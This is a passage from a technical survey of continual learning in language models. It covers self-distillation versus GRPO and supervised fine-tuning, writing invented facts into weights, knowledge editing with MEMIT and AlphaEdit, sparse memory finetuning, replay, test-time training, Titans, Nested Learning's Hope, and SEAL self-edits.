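GRPO also finished well ahead of SDPO on two other models. On one of them, supervised fine-tuning did even worse than SDPO, scoring zero on every benchmark after three stages.

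### The feedback loop between teacher and student

The version with a moving teacher collapsed during the tool-use stage, when the student began endlessly repeating the formatting command for a final answer. Math and science answers had required this command, but tool use needed a different format. Once the student overused the command, the running average shifted the teacher's weights the same way. The teacher then gave the command a high probability, which trained the student to use it even more. Because the teacher and student came to agree closely, the loss could be low even though training was failing.

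At $\alpha=0.05$, only about 8% of the teacher's original weights remain in the average after 50 steps, the length of the math stage. A smaller $\alpha$ slows the loop but leaves the teacher further behind the student. Wang and colleagues therefore tried refreshing the teacher at intervals and freezing it in between. Every $k$ steps, the program moves the teacher a fraction $\gamma$ of the way toward the student. To match the total movement of a running average, it uses

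$$\gamma = 1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

which is about 0.40 for $\alpha=0.05$ and $k=10$. After math training, this raised competition-math accuracy from 34.4% to 55.0%, and the average over five benchmarks from 65.3% to 71.8%. Replacing the teacher completely with the current student at each refresh did slightly better, with an average of 72.9%, compared with 71.9% for a frozen teacher. These results come from math training alone, so they don't establish that refreshing and freezing prevents forgetting over a sequence of skills.

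Even without a feedback loop, a frozen teacher can pull the student further from the original model than necessary. In the earlier example, suppose the teacher has seen a solution that uses B and gives A 30% and B 70%. It is always correct, but its divergence from the original model is 1.36 nats, 0.45 more than the minimum. Wang and colleagues prove that this excess equals the teacher's divergence from the model closest to the original with the same success rate. The student still trains on its own text, but the teacher can favor a particular wording or line of reasoning when others would work equally well.

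However, the comparison with GRPO was uneven, because SDPO used a learning rate ten times higher and four times as many questions per batch. These settings changed the weights more, which could account for some of the forgetting. A lower learning rate might have preserved more skills but slowed learning.

The results for SDFT and SDPO are therefore compatible. SDFT learned from outside demonstrations and did well in a 7-billion-parameter model that gave fairly short answers, while Wang and colleagues mainly used reasoning models that wrote up to about 14,000 tokens per answer. But SDFT's teacher is also a moving average of the student, so the same feedback loop could occur with SDFT.

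### When does self-distillation preserve skills?

In *Learning without Overwriting*, Uemura and Suzuki (2026) identify conditions under which self-distillation should not cause forgetting. They model reasoning as a path through a graph, with a few key steps and many routine ones. The teacher's hint contains only the key steps, so self-distillation changes the model's choices only where those steps begin. Supervised fine-tuning on a full solution changes every choice along the path, including routine ones that older tasks also use.

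Under their assumptions, self-distillation on later tasks never makes the correct key steps of an earlier task less likely. Supervised fine-tuning eventually removes nearly all the probability from old solutions that conflict with the new ones. The assumptions are strong. Related tasks must never require different key steps from the same point, and the original model must usually reach the right points and give each key step at least a small probability.

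Uemura and Suzuki also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on algebra and then probability. The model kept its algebra skills with self-distillation but lost many of them with supervised fine-tuning. However, their version of self-distillation changed the teacher's probabilities only where the student had gone wrong, and capped the change at 0.1 nats. These restrictions, which SDFT lacks, help produce the localized updates that the theory describes.

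An independent test of SDFT supports the view that the model must already be close to solving the task for the method to work. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) compared SDFT with supervised fine-tuning on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. After training on tool use, SDFT preserved older abilities better in three of the four. But every model learned less from SDFT than from supervised fine-tuning, on average across tool use and three science subjects. SDFT lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on tool use from 52.6% to 35.1%, while its older abilities stayed the same on average. SDFT was also poor at teaching the models recent news they did not know. If the student starts with a wrong answer, the teacher can only give feedback on text that doesn't lead to the right one.

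Zhu and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data for all methods, while SDFT's inventors tuned each method separately. Better settings might therefore have improved SDFT's results. Still, good retention alone is weak evidence for a method, because a model that learned nothing new would also keep its old skills.

In a proposed compromise, the teacher still sees the demonstration, but the student trains on the demonstration's text instead of its own. All four models learned tool use better with this method than with SDFT, but three of them retained less of their earlier skills. The teacher's probabilities seem to help with learning, and training on the student's own text seems to help more with retention.

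Showing the teacher a full solution may give it too much information when the model being trained reasons at length. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, used self-distillation with complete solutions to train five reasoning models on math. All five got worse at competition math, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. The loss appeared mainly when the models could write long answers. The models also checked their work less often after training.

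A teacher model that is given the solution is less likely to write "wait" or "maybe", so its feedback discourages the student from reconsidering. But the student won't have the solution to new problems. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full solution. With a larger teacher, the smallest model's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher had no hint, but fell to 35.0% when it had the full solution.

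Kaur and colleagues found a kind of forgetting that short-answer benchmarks can miss, although they did not test sequences of skills. A model may keep its knowledge but lose the habit of correcting itself. This damage is not inevitable, since SDFT raised a reasoning model's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%. Kaur and colleagues say short hints are already in commercial use, citing the training of Composer 2.5, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor.

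### Short sequences and small models

The longest sequence in these experiments had four skills, and SDPO and GRPO trained for at most 50 steps on each. A model that learned from its work every day would go through hundreds of updates a year. Learning a single skill with SDFT lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on older benchmarks by 0.1 to 1.0 points. One such loss is small, but nobody has tested whether these losses would accumulate over a hundred skills.

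The models were also far smaller than the leading ones. Larger models should make better teachers because they learn more from their prompts, and SDFT's advantage did grow with size up to 14 billion parameters. But that comparison measured only how well each model learned chemistry, not how much it forgot.

The main comparisons also leave out replay. A developer that still has its original training data could use replay with supervised fine-tuning or combine it with on-policy training. Without a comparison with replay, it is hard to know how much self-distillation would add to what developers can already do.

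## Can new facts be written into a model's weights one after another?

A few dozen training steps can write a new fact into a language model's weights, but later writes soon make the fact hard to use. In the most detailed study so far, a model that learned one fact after another from varied examples correctly answered 46% of questions about earlier facts after 20 writes, and about 25% after 100. With the same facts in its prompt, the model could use them most of the time.

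### Reciting a fact and using it

In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, O'Neill (2026) wrote invented facts into Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. One of them is that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Like this one, most of the facts contradict a familiar rule, so the model can't guess them from general knowledge.

A model that has memorized the sentence can recite Zorvathine's unusual property. Using the fact requires combining it with other knowledge. For example, when asked whether a solid Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen, the model has to take into account how cold liquid nitrogen is and conclude that the container would melt.

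O'Neill trained a separate LoRA adapter on each of 247 facts, using two methods. One repeated a bare statement of the fact in two simple framings. The other used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and worked implications. The table shows percent accuracy after 24 training steps on the bare statement and 96 on the varied examples. Without the fact, the model scored 1% to 7%.

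| Question type | Example | Bare statement | Varied examples | Fact in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | State Zorvathine's unusual property | 97 | 88 | 99 |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | 95 | 83 | 93 |
| Application | How would you liquefy it? | 52 | 73 | 91 |
| Composition | Could it hold liquid nitrogen? | 40 | 60 | 83 |
| Counterfactual | Does cooling melt it or freeze it? | 23 | 45–50 | 75 |

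Training longer on the bare statement did not help the model use the fact. Accuracy on the counterfactual questions was still 21% to 23% after 192 steps.

O'Neill graded every answer twice to measure how often the model recited a fact without drawing the conclusion. The strict grade required the right conclusion, while the lenient grade also accepted the fact that implied it. If the model answers the liquid nitrogen question by repeating that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it passes only the lenient grade. In a controlled test on 32 facts, the gap between the two grades was 27.4 points after bare-statement training. Training on 24 varied restatements reduced the gap to 5.4 points, although none of them contained a conclusion. Training on examples that stated conclusions gave slightly worse results, so varied wording seems to matter more than practice at inference.

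Even when trained on varied examples, the model performed much worse than it did with the fact in its prompt. In *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?*, Shah, Ghazi and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models could retrieve individual new facts but struggled to reason across several of them.

Reinforcement learning preserved old skills well in other experiments but failed here. The model never produced the invented answers on its own, so GRPO had almost nothing to reward. Self-distillation avoids this problem because the teacher has the fact in its prompt. When the student trained on its own text, self-distillation scored 77% to 78% immediately after a write, compared with 71% to 72% for ordinary training on varied examples.

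### What later facts do to earlier ones

O'Neill then wrote 20 facts in sequence, merging each adapter into the model before training the next. Accuracy on earlier facts was 46% with varied examples and 1% with bare statements. On a second set of invented facts, it was 37% and 3%. In longer sequences with varied examples, accuracy leveled off at 25% to 28% by the hundredth write.

These results might suggest that a fact lasts longer if the model has learned to use it. O'Neill tested this by independently varying the training data for the earlier fact and for ten later facts. The table shows how many questions the model still answered correctly, out of those it had answered correctly right after learning the earlier fact.

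| Training data for the earlier fact | Later facts: bare statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The data used to teach the later facts accounted for nearly all the difference. Training on bare statements probably damages the model broadly, because it also made the model much worse at using facts in its prompt. It may also change the weights more, since O'Neill did not control the size of each update.

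The model kept traces of facts it had forgotten. After 20 bare-statement writes, facts that the model could no longer answer any question about still had more than half of the log-probability gained in their original training. About 69% of the wrong answers about them contained a fact written later. O'Neill concludes that the model stores a fact but ties it to particular questions, and later training redirects those questions to newer facts. The evidence is indirect, because log-probability was measured only for the original sentence. But the model also had trouble combining two facts that it could use separately, even before later writes interfered.

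Protecting the earlier facts directly did not work. One method removed the part of each update that would raise the loss on them, much as orthogonal gradient descent does. Retention improved by 1.4 points, no more than it did from removing a random part of the same size. The method's calculation predicted the effect of the next update well, but not the effect of writing 15 facts in a row.

The most promising result comes from self-distillation with the original model as a frozen teacher. In a test with five earlier facts and 15 later ones, writing the later facts this way caused no measurable loss of the earlier ones when the student trained on text the teacher had written in advance. But five facts are too few to rely on. In sequences of 100 writes, retention was 39% to 44% using the same method with varied data, compared with a score of 77% when the facts were in the prompt.

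O'Neill concludes that facts belong in the prompt if a model must combine them or keep them through many later writes. Weights can still serve as a cache if the original text is stored elsewhere. The evidence comes from one family of small models and from facts that mostly contradict what the model knew. Such facts may be harder to retain than ordinary news.

### Editing selected weights

Knowledge editing tries to avoid broad damage by changing only the weights that seem to hold a particular fact. In the most common approach, the editor picks a weight matrix $W$ in the middle of the network. When the model reads a phrase such as "the capital of France", this matrix receives a vector $k$, the key, and outputs $Wk$, the value. The editor searches for a new value $v$ that would make the model give the desired answer, then changes the matrix so that it outputs $v$:

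$$W' = W + \frac{(v-Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Suppose $W$ is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. To make the key (1, 1) give (3, 1), the formula adds 1 to both entries in the first row. This also changes the output for the related key (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (2, 0). Only keys perpendicular to (1, 1) are unaffected. Practical editing methods adjust the formula to disturb common inputs less, which reduces this interference but doesn't eliminate it.

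The damage can also feed on itself. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, show that each edit changes the matrix's squared length as follows:

$$\|W'\|^2=\|W\|^2+\frac{\|v\|^2-\|Wk\|^2}{\|k\|^2}$$

In the example, it grows from 2 to 6. Editors tend to produce new values that are longer than the old ones, and these values get even longer as the matrix grows. The matrix therefore grows roughly exponentially until the model stops working properly. In Llama-3-8B, this happened after about 400 edits with an editor called MEMIT and 4,000 with a newer one called AlphaEdit.

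Liu and colleagues address this problem by rescaling each new value to the length typical of the unedited model. With this change, MEMIT worked for about 1,500 edits, and AlphaEdit was still working at the end of a test with 20,877. By then, AlphaEdit's score on edited facts was 98%, but its score on neighboring facts that should have stayed the same had fallen from 90% to 60%.

Other researchers locate the damage elsewhere. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, point out that a model's internal activations hardly vary in some directions, so even a small edit can be far larger than the normal variation there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, blame disruption of the strongest directions in the weight matrices. Protecting those directions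 largely preserved general abilities in tests with up to 20,000 edits. More than one explanation could be right, but the success of this remedy is better evidence than Ren and colleagues' correlations, which did not hold for AlphaEdit.

Edited facts are also hard for models to use. Ren and colleagues made many edits in a row to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. With most editors, the model then answered almost nothing correctly. With AlphaEdit, it answered 46% of direct questions about the new facts, but only 8% of questions that required using them, such as by reversing a relation. A simple system that looked up the facts and put them in the prompt scored 90% and 45%, respectively. The edited model sometimes began with the right answer, then switched to the outdated one as it reasoned.

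Ordinary fine-tuning may work better than editing methods for long sequences of updates. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025), which O'Neill cites, continual fine-tuning with merged adapters outperformed the editing methods tested at around 100,000 updates.

### Updating only a few memory slots

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave each fact a small set of weights of its own. They used a model with 1.3 billion parameters in which a memory layer, a table of a million slots, replaced part of one ordinary layer. For each token, the model reads only 128 of the slots. Sparse memory fine-tuning updates the slots that the new text uses unusually often and freezes everything else. It scores slot $i$ by

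$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the new batch reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches of general text, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that read it at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches. A slot that all of them read scores zero, however often the new text uses it. Such a slot probably helps with grammar or other general tasks. If a slot accounts for 1% of the new batch's reads and only nine background batches read it, its score is 0.046. For single facts, the program updated the 500 slots with the highest scores.

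Lin and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

The optimizer contributed to this result. Sparse updates already caused less forgetting when every method used AdamW, and switching them to plain gradient descent reduced forgetting further. One likely reason is that AdamW's momentum and weight decay can change a slot even when its current gradient is zero. With full fine-tuning and LoRA, gradient descent also reduced forgetting, but the model learned less.

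These figures measure damage to older knowledge, and the trivia questions mainly test recall. They don't show that a model could combine the new facts or draw conclusions from them, so they don't contradict O'Neill's results.

The method also needs a model with memory layers, which most models lack. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues added them to an existing model with half a billion parameters in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026). Gupta, Shah and colleagues tested the method on medical exam questions in a follow-up, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026). Accuracy rose by 2.5 points, while two measures of older abilities stayed within about a point of their original values. LoRA and full fine-tuning caused more forgetting but also raised accuracy more, so sparse memory finetuning may forget less partly because it learns less.

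### Capacity, learning rate and replay

A model can also forget because it has no capacity left. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite estimates in *Forgetting in Language Models* that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. They pretrained two models of 6 million parameters on English and some Spanish, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then trained both further on Spanish. With a penalty for changing its old outputs, the first model improved its Spanish without losing English. The second had little capacity left, so any improvement in its Spanish made its English worse.

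A lack of capacity is unlikely to explain most of the forgetting in O'Neill's experiments. Twenty sentences contain very little information for a model with 4 billion parameters, and the same number of later facts caused far less forgetting when the training examples were varied.

The learning rate affects forgetting even when the model has spare capacity. Marek and colleagues found that a lower rate during fine-tuning reduced forgetting, but training took proportionally more steps and the benefit eventually leveled off. They did not compare optimizers.

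Replay had a larger effect than model size and made high learning rates usable. To generate the replay text, Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model, gave it only the marker that begins a document and let it write. They then trained the model with the loss

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

where the second term is the KL divergence on the generated text. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, this way with almost no loss on three general benchmarks. Text from another model's training data worked equally well with this penalty. But ordinary next-token training on that text made forgetting worse than using no replay at all, perhaps because the model had to learn an unfamiliar mix of text.

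Most of the other experiments used models of up to 46 million parameters and a single new task, so they don't test long sequences of facts. Self-generated replay would probably protect general abilities better than individual facts. A model writing freely will rarely mention Zorvathine, and O'Neill found that models could not reliably list the facts they had learned. A developer could replay stored copies of the facts instead, but could also put those copies straight into the prompt.

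### The cost of storing a fact

Writing a fact into the weights takes more compute at first than putting it in the prompt, which takes a little compute every time the model processes the prompt. O'Neill's sequences used 24 generated examples and 192 training steps per fact, with one example per step. If an example is 50 tokens long and training on a token takes three times as much compute as reading it, training on each fact takes as much compute as reading 28,800 tokens, not counting the compute used to generate the examples. That is enough to read a 20-token sentence in 1,440 prompts.

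With 100 facts, the break-even point is still 1,440 prompts if every prompt contains all of them. If a search program adds only the one relevant fact, the break-even point rises to 144,000. A popular chatbot might reach that number quickly, but an assistant that remembers one customer's preferences probably never would. Knowledge editing involves a similar trade-off. Ren and colleagues found that changing the weights took longer than storing text but did not slow down the model's answers the way looking up facts did.

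This comparison favors storing facts in the weights because it assumes that a fact remains usable once written. At the retention rates in O'Neill's longer sequences, a developer would have to write the same facts repeatedly, and each write could interfere with other facts.

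## Can a model learn how to update itself?

A model can learn to change some of its own weights while it reads a long text. A 3-billion-parameter model that does this has predicted text slightly better than an ordinary transformer, but it is much worse at finding exact details, and the changes to its weights normally disappear when the text ends. Other models have learned to write training data that makes lasting changes to their weights, but these changes still cause forgetting.

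These methods all use two loops. An inner loop runs during use and changes the fast weights, $W$. An outer loop runs beforehand and trains the slow weights, $\theta$, so that the inner loop's changes are useful. In the simplest form,

$$W_i = W_{i-1}-\eta\,\nabla \ell_i(W_{i-1};\theta), \qquad \min_{\theta,\,W_0}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \ell_i(W_{i-1};\theta)\Big]$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on chunk $i$ of the new data. The sum scores each chunk with the weights from before the model trained on it, so an update only helps if it carries over to later chunks. A learned optimizer has the same two loops, but its outer loop trains the update rule. Here the rule is often plain gradient descent, and the outer loop looks for slow weights and starting weights $W_0$ from which gradient descent works well.

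### Slow weights that reduce interference

The two-weight model that forgot task A shows what good slow weights can do. Task A had input (1, 1) and target 2, and task B had input (1, 0) and target 3. Training on B made the output on A wrong because both inputs use the first weight. Suppose a slow layer first converts each input $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(x_1-x_2,\ x_2)$. The inputs become (0, 1) and (1, 0), so they no longer share a weight. The fast weights that originally solved task A become (1, 2), and training on B changes them to (3, 2), which still gives 2 on A. In the original coordinates these weights are (3, −1), the solution to both tasks that ordinary gradient descent did not find.

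Khurram Javed and Martha White trained slow layers for this purpose in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning* (2019). In their inner loop, the last layers of a network learned from a stream of examples, one class after another. The outer loop adjusted the earlier layers to speed up this learning and limit forgetting of older classes. On long series of handwritten characters, the network forgot less than one with ordinary pretrained layers. The outer loop also made the representation sparse, with few units active for any one input, which reduces overlap as in the example.

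Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, in *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025), used networks that generate changes to their own weights as they read labeled examples. These networks forgot earlier tasks unless the outer loss included performance on those tasks. With that loss, the learned method beat hand-designed methods that don't use replay on a standard series of digit-recognition tasks. These tasks are tiny compared with language modeling, but the result suggests that the outer loop must reward retention for the networks to learn it.

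### A memory that trains on the text

Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every token, and compares each new token with all the stored keys. This gives nearly exact recall, but the work per token grows with the length of the text. Test-time training instead stores the associations in the weights of a small network $g$, whose size stays fixed. In the basic layer, as Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) describe it in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, slow matrices turn each token's vector into a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$. The layer takes a gradient step on

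$$\ell_t(W)=\tfrac12\,\|g(k_t;W)-v_t\|^2$$

and then outputs $g(q_t;W_t)$. If $g$ is a single matrix, the step is

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\eta\,(v_t-W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

This is the delta rule. With $\eta = 1/(k_t^\top k_t)$, it is also the formula that knowledge editors use to insert a fact. Linear attention, an older kind of fast-weight layer, adds $v_tk_t^\top$ instead. Suppose the key (1, 0) is paired first with the value 3 and later with 5. Linear attention returns 8, while the delta rule with $\eta=1$ returns 5 because it adds only the difference between the new value and the stored one.

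Fast weights can forget too, because each write also changes what overlapping keys return. Knowledge editing has the same problem. A larger network can store more, but any memory of fixed size eventually has to discard details.

Updating after every token would be slow because each update depends on the previous one. So the program splits the text into chunks, computes all the gradients for a chunk in parallel, using the weights from the start of that chunk, and then updates the weights. Attention over a short window usually covers the most recent tokens.

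### Titans

Titans, a design from Google researchers, uses a multi-layer network as its memory and gradually fades out old content. In its main tests, the model must find a "needle", such as a number, hidden in a long text. At 16,000 tokens, *Titans* (2025) reports scores of 97.4% for a version that combines the memory with attention, 80.2% for the memory alone and 4.4% for an earlier test-time training layer.

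Full attention still recalls details better than the memory alone. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Titans scored 75.4% at finding numbers hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, while a transformer scored 94.2%. When the hidden item was a long random identifier, the scores fell to 21.2% and 40.8%. Titans did better on ordinary language modeling, with a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text (15.6 against 17.9) when both models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens.

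Titans also outperformed GPT-4 on BABILong, a benchmark that scatters the facts needed for simple reasoning through very long documents. But the researchers fine-tuned Titans for this benchmark and used GPT-4 without fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence about general ability.

Titans was published without code, so *Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) reimplemented it and tested it on filling in missing words, forecasting and recommending products. Titans did not always beat established methods, which the paper attributes to splitting the input into chunks, but adding its memory to attention consistently improved on attention alone.

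### End-to-end test-time training

The basic layer learns to match keys with values, which is only indirectly related to predicting text. Tandon and colleagues replaced this inner loss with the model's ordinary next-token loss. Their model is a transformer whose attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it takes one gradient step on the text it has just read. The step changes only the feed-forward layers (which process each token separately) in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect knowledge from pretraining.

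During training, the program processes every text as it would at test time, running the inner updates and adding up the losses. It then differentiates through the updates to improve the starting weights. A text of 128,000 tokens requires 128 updates, far fewer than the 2,000 steps commonly unrolled when meta-training learned optimizers.

The outer loop makes a large difference. A small experiment on texts of 128 tokens used a model without attention, so the inner updates were its only memory of earlier tokens. The updates barely helped when the model started from ordinary pretrained weights, but with meta-trained starting weights it predicted almost as well as a model with full attention.

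The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. The self-updating model had a lower loss than full attention at every context length tested, up to 128,000 tokens. At that length it was also 2.7 times faster. Most of its advantage in loss came from tokens early in the text, and the two models had similar losses near the end of the context.

The results on hidden needles were very different. The table shows the share that each model found in texts of 128,000 tokens.

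| Hidden item | Full attention | 8,000-token window, no updates | 8,000-token window with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass key | 99% | 7% | 6% |
| Number | 86% | 5% | 5% |
| Long random identifier | 64% | 5% | 3% |

An 8,000-token window covers about 6% of the text, so the model apparently found only needles that were still inside the window. The updates capture what helps with prediction, perhaps the topic and style of a book, but not a string that appears once. An assistant that must remember an account number would still need attention or external memory.

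The gain in loss is also modest. For models of 760 million parameters reading 8,000 tokens, the loss was 2.827 with full attention, 2.818 with a key-value memory similar to the one in Titans and 2.805 with the end-to-end method. Achieving the same 0.022 reduction by scaling up training with full attention would take about 16% more compute, based on the exponent of 0.054 from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. That estimate ignores the compute used by the inner loop. The advantage over full attention shrank as models grew to about 760 million parameters and then roughly leveled off, so there is no sign of a compute multiplier that grows with scale.

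### What Nested Learning reinterprets

Nested Learning describes a whole neural network, including its optimizer, as a set of memories that learn at different speeds. The simplest case is momentum, which adds the latest gradient $g$ to a running total $u$. This is equivalent to one gradient-descent step on the loss $-\langle u,g\rangle$, which is lower when $u$ agrees more with $g$. Momentum can therefore be seen as a small memory that trains on gradients, much as linear attention trains on tokens. Behrouz and colleagues extend the argument to Adam, Muon and other optimizers, and describe pretraining as in-context learning with a very large context.

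This reinterpretation is useful mainly as a source of new designs. It does not change what existing methods compute, so a transformer trained with Adam does the same arithmetic and forgets just as much under either description. Some of the ideas behind it are old. In 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that program fast weights, and in 1993 he proposed a weight matrix that modifies itself.

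One of these is an optimizer with a longer memory. With the usual $\beta=0.9$, the latest seven gradients make up just over half of the momentum and the latest 44 make up 99%, so it soon contains almost nothing about earlier tasks. The M3 optimizer (Multi-scale Momentum Muon) therefore keeps a fast momentum, $M^{\text{fast}}$, and a slow one, $M^{\text{slow}}$, which it updates only once every fixed number of steps. It changes the weights by

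$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\mathrm{orth}(M^{\text{fast}}_t)+\alpha\,\mathrm{orth}(M^{\text{slow}}_t)}{\sqrt{V_t+\epsilon}}$$

where $V_t$ accumulates squared gradients, as in Adam, and $\alpha$ sets the influence of the slow momentum.

M3 reached lower training and test loss than AdamW and Muon on image classifiers with 24 million and 86 million parameters. It was slower than Muon on language models, and Behrouz and colleagues warn that its overhead may make it hard to use on larger networks. These tests don't show that M3 reduces forgetting. Storing old gradients may not be enough to do so, because M3 adds them to the update, while orthogonal gradient descent uses stored directions to block harmful changes.

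### Hope

Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* presents its main new model, Hope, as a proof of concept. Hope has a fast part that modifies itself and a slower part called the continuum memory system.

In Titans, fixed slow matrices compute the keys and values. In Hope, these matrices are themselves memories that change as the model reads, and so are the parts that set the learning rate $\eta_t$ and the retention $\alpha_t$. Each memory $j$ also produces its own target, $\hat v^{(j)}_t$, by processing the current value $v_t$. Its update is

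$$W^{(j)}_t=W^{(j)}_{t-1}\big(\alpha_tI-\eta_t\,k_tk_t^\top\big)-\eta_t\,\nabla\ell\big(W^{(j)}_{t-1};\,k_t,\hat v^{(j)}_t\big)$$

The first term fades the old content, most strongly in the direction of the current key, and the second writes the new association. Since the memories determine $k_t$, $\hat v_t$, $\eta_t$ and $\alpha_t$, what the model has read so far affects how it learns from the next token. The outer loop trains the memories' starting states. Hope is therefore closer to a learned optimizer than end-to-end test-time training is, although the form of its update is still hand-designed.

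The continuum memory system replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of feed-forward layers, each updated at its own interval. A layer with an interval of 512 tokens would change 16 times while the model reads 8,192 tokens, and one with an interval of 2,048 would change four times. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every token and the feed-forward layers never change during use, with nothing in between. The idea is that a slower layer may still hold what a faster one has overwritten.

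Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope from scratch with up to 1.3 billion parameters. At that size, its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 14.4, compared with 15.6 for Titans and 17.9 for the transformer. It also had the best average score on common-sense questions. Hope solved problems that require tracking a changing state, such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones, while the transformer failed at them. But the transformer, which uses full attention, was better at recalling facts from a document, scoring 67.3% on one such test compared with Hope's 41.9%.

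Removing the continuum memory system alone from Hope raised perplexity from 12.2 to 13.0, while removing the adaptive keys or values alone raised it to 13.8 or 13.9. The self-modifying part therefore seems to account for more of Hope's advantage in language modeling than the part meant for long-term memory.

### Does Hope forget less?

For the continual-learning tests, Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama models with about 3 and 8 billion parameters. They kept the attention layers, gave the feed-forward layers different update intervals and continued pretraining on 15 billion tokens. The models then had to sort texts into a growing set of categories. The three datasets covered 150 types of request, 77 types of banking question and 70 encyclopedia topics. The converted models were more accurate than both elastic weight consolidation and a method with a separate external learner. They were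 also more accurate than a Llama model that got the same extra pretraining and used in-context learning.

In a harder test, the model read material on Manchu and then on Kalamang, two languages it had not seen in pretraining, and translated from both into English. In-context learning worked when the model studied one language at a time. When it studied both in sequence, its performance fell almost to the level it had reached without the material. Hope improved with more memory levels, and with three extra levels it nearly matched the single-language performance of in-context learning.

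These results are encouraging, but two languages make a very short sequence, and the baselines Behrouz and colleagues describe don't include replay. They also write that forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network of limited capacity has to drop some information to make room for more.

There is little independent evidence. In *HOPE*, smallhours19 notes that Google has released no official code or weights, and describes a reproduction with 30.6 million parameters. The model could recall hidden text, but training it required stabilizing measures that the original paper doesn't mention, and smallhours19 reports no test of continual learning. In *Nested Learning Reproduction*, another programmer, kmccleary3301, reproduced the update rules without trying to match the full-scale results. By default, that version does not pass gradients back through the inner updates, which avoids instability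 but removes part of what the outer loop is supposed to learn from.

*VisionHOPE* (2026), which adapts the self-modifying part to image models, also found the unrestricted update unstable and had to control the step size. It left out the continuum memory system, which would have needed an additional loss to learn from during use. Instability may therefore be a general problem with Hope's design, which would be unsurprising given that its memory can change its own learning rate.

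### SEAL and self-written training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) presents SEAL, which updates a model's ordinary weights by ordinary fine-tuning and uses an outer loop to teach the model what to train on. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. SEAL fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on the self-edit, then tests the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the text. It repeats this with several self-edits and trains the model to write more like the one that led to the best score. Training was unstable when the researchers tried GRPO and PPO for the outer loop.

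Models trained with SEAL answered 47.0% of reading-comprehension questions correctly without the passage in front of them, compared with 33.5% for models fine-tuned on the passage itself. SEAL's self-edits also worked better than training data from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. These results fit O'Neill's finding that models can use a fact better after training on varied examples than on a bare statement. SEAL learns which variations help by trying them, though each trial requires a separate round of fine-tuning.

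For abstract puzzles with colored grids, the self-edit instead specifies how to create extra examples, such as by rotating the grids, and settings such as the learning rate. Reinforcement learning raised the share of a 1-billion-parameter model's self-edits that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%. Putting the examples in the prompt instead solved none of the puzzles. The test had only eight puzzles, with five self-edits each, and the researchers had chosen puzzles they knew this kind of training could solve.

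*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the model or the software around it. In SEAL, a self-edit can contain only training data and settings for a fixed update procedure, so a person still decides how the data changes the weights.

SEAL does not prevent forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for one passage after another, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, although the model did not collapse. The reward may be part of the reason, since it depends only on the current passage. A self-edit that teaches this passage well gets the same reward whether or not it damages accuracy on others. Testing each candidate on older passages too would correct this, much as Irie and colleagues included old tasks in their outer loss, but it would further slow an already slow process.

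### Does anything last beyond the session?

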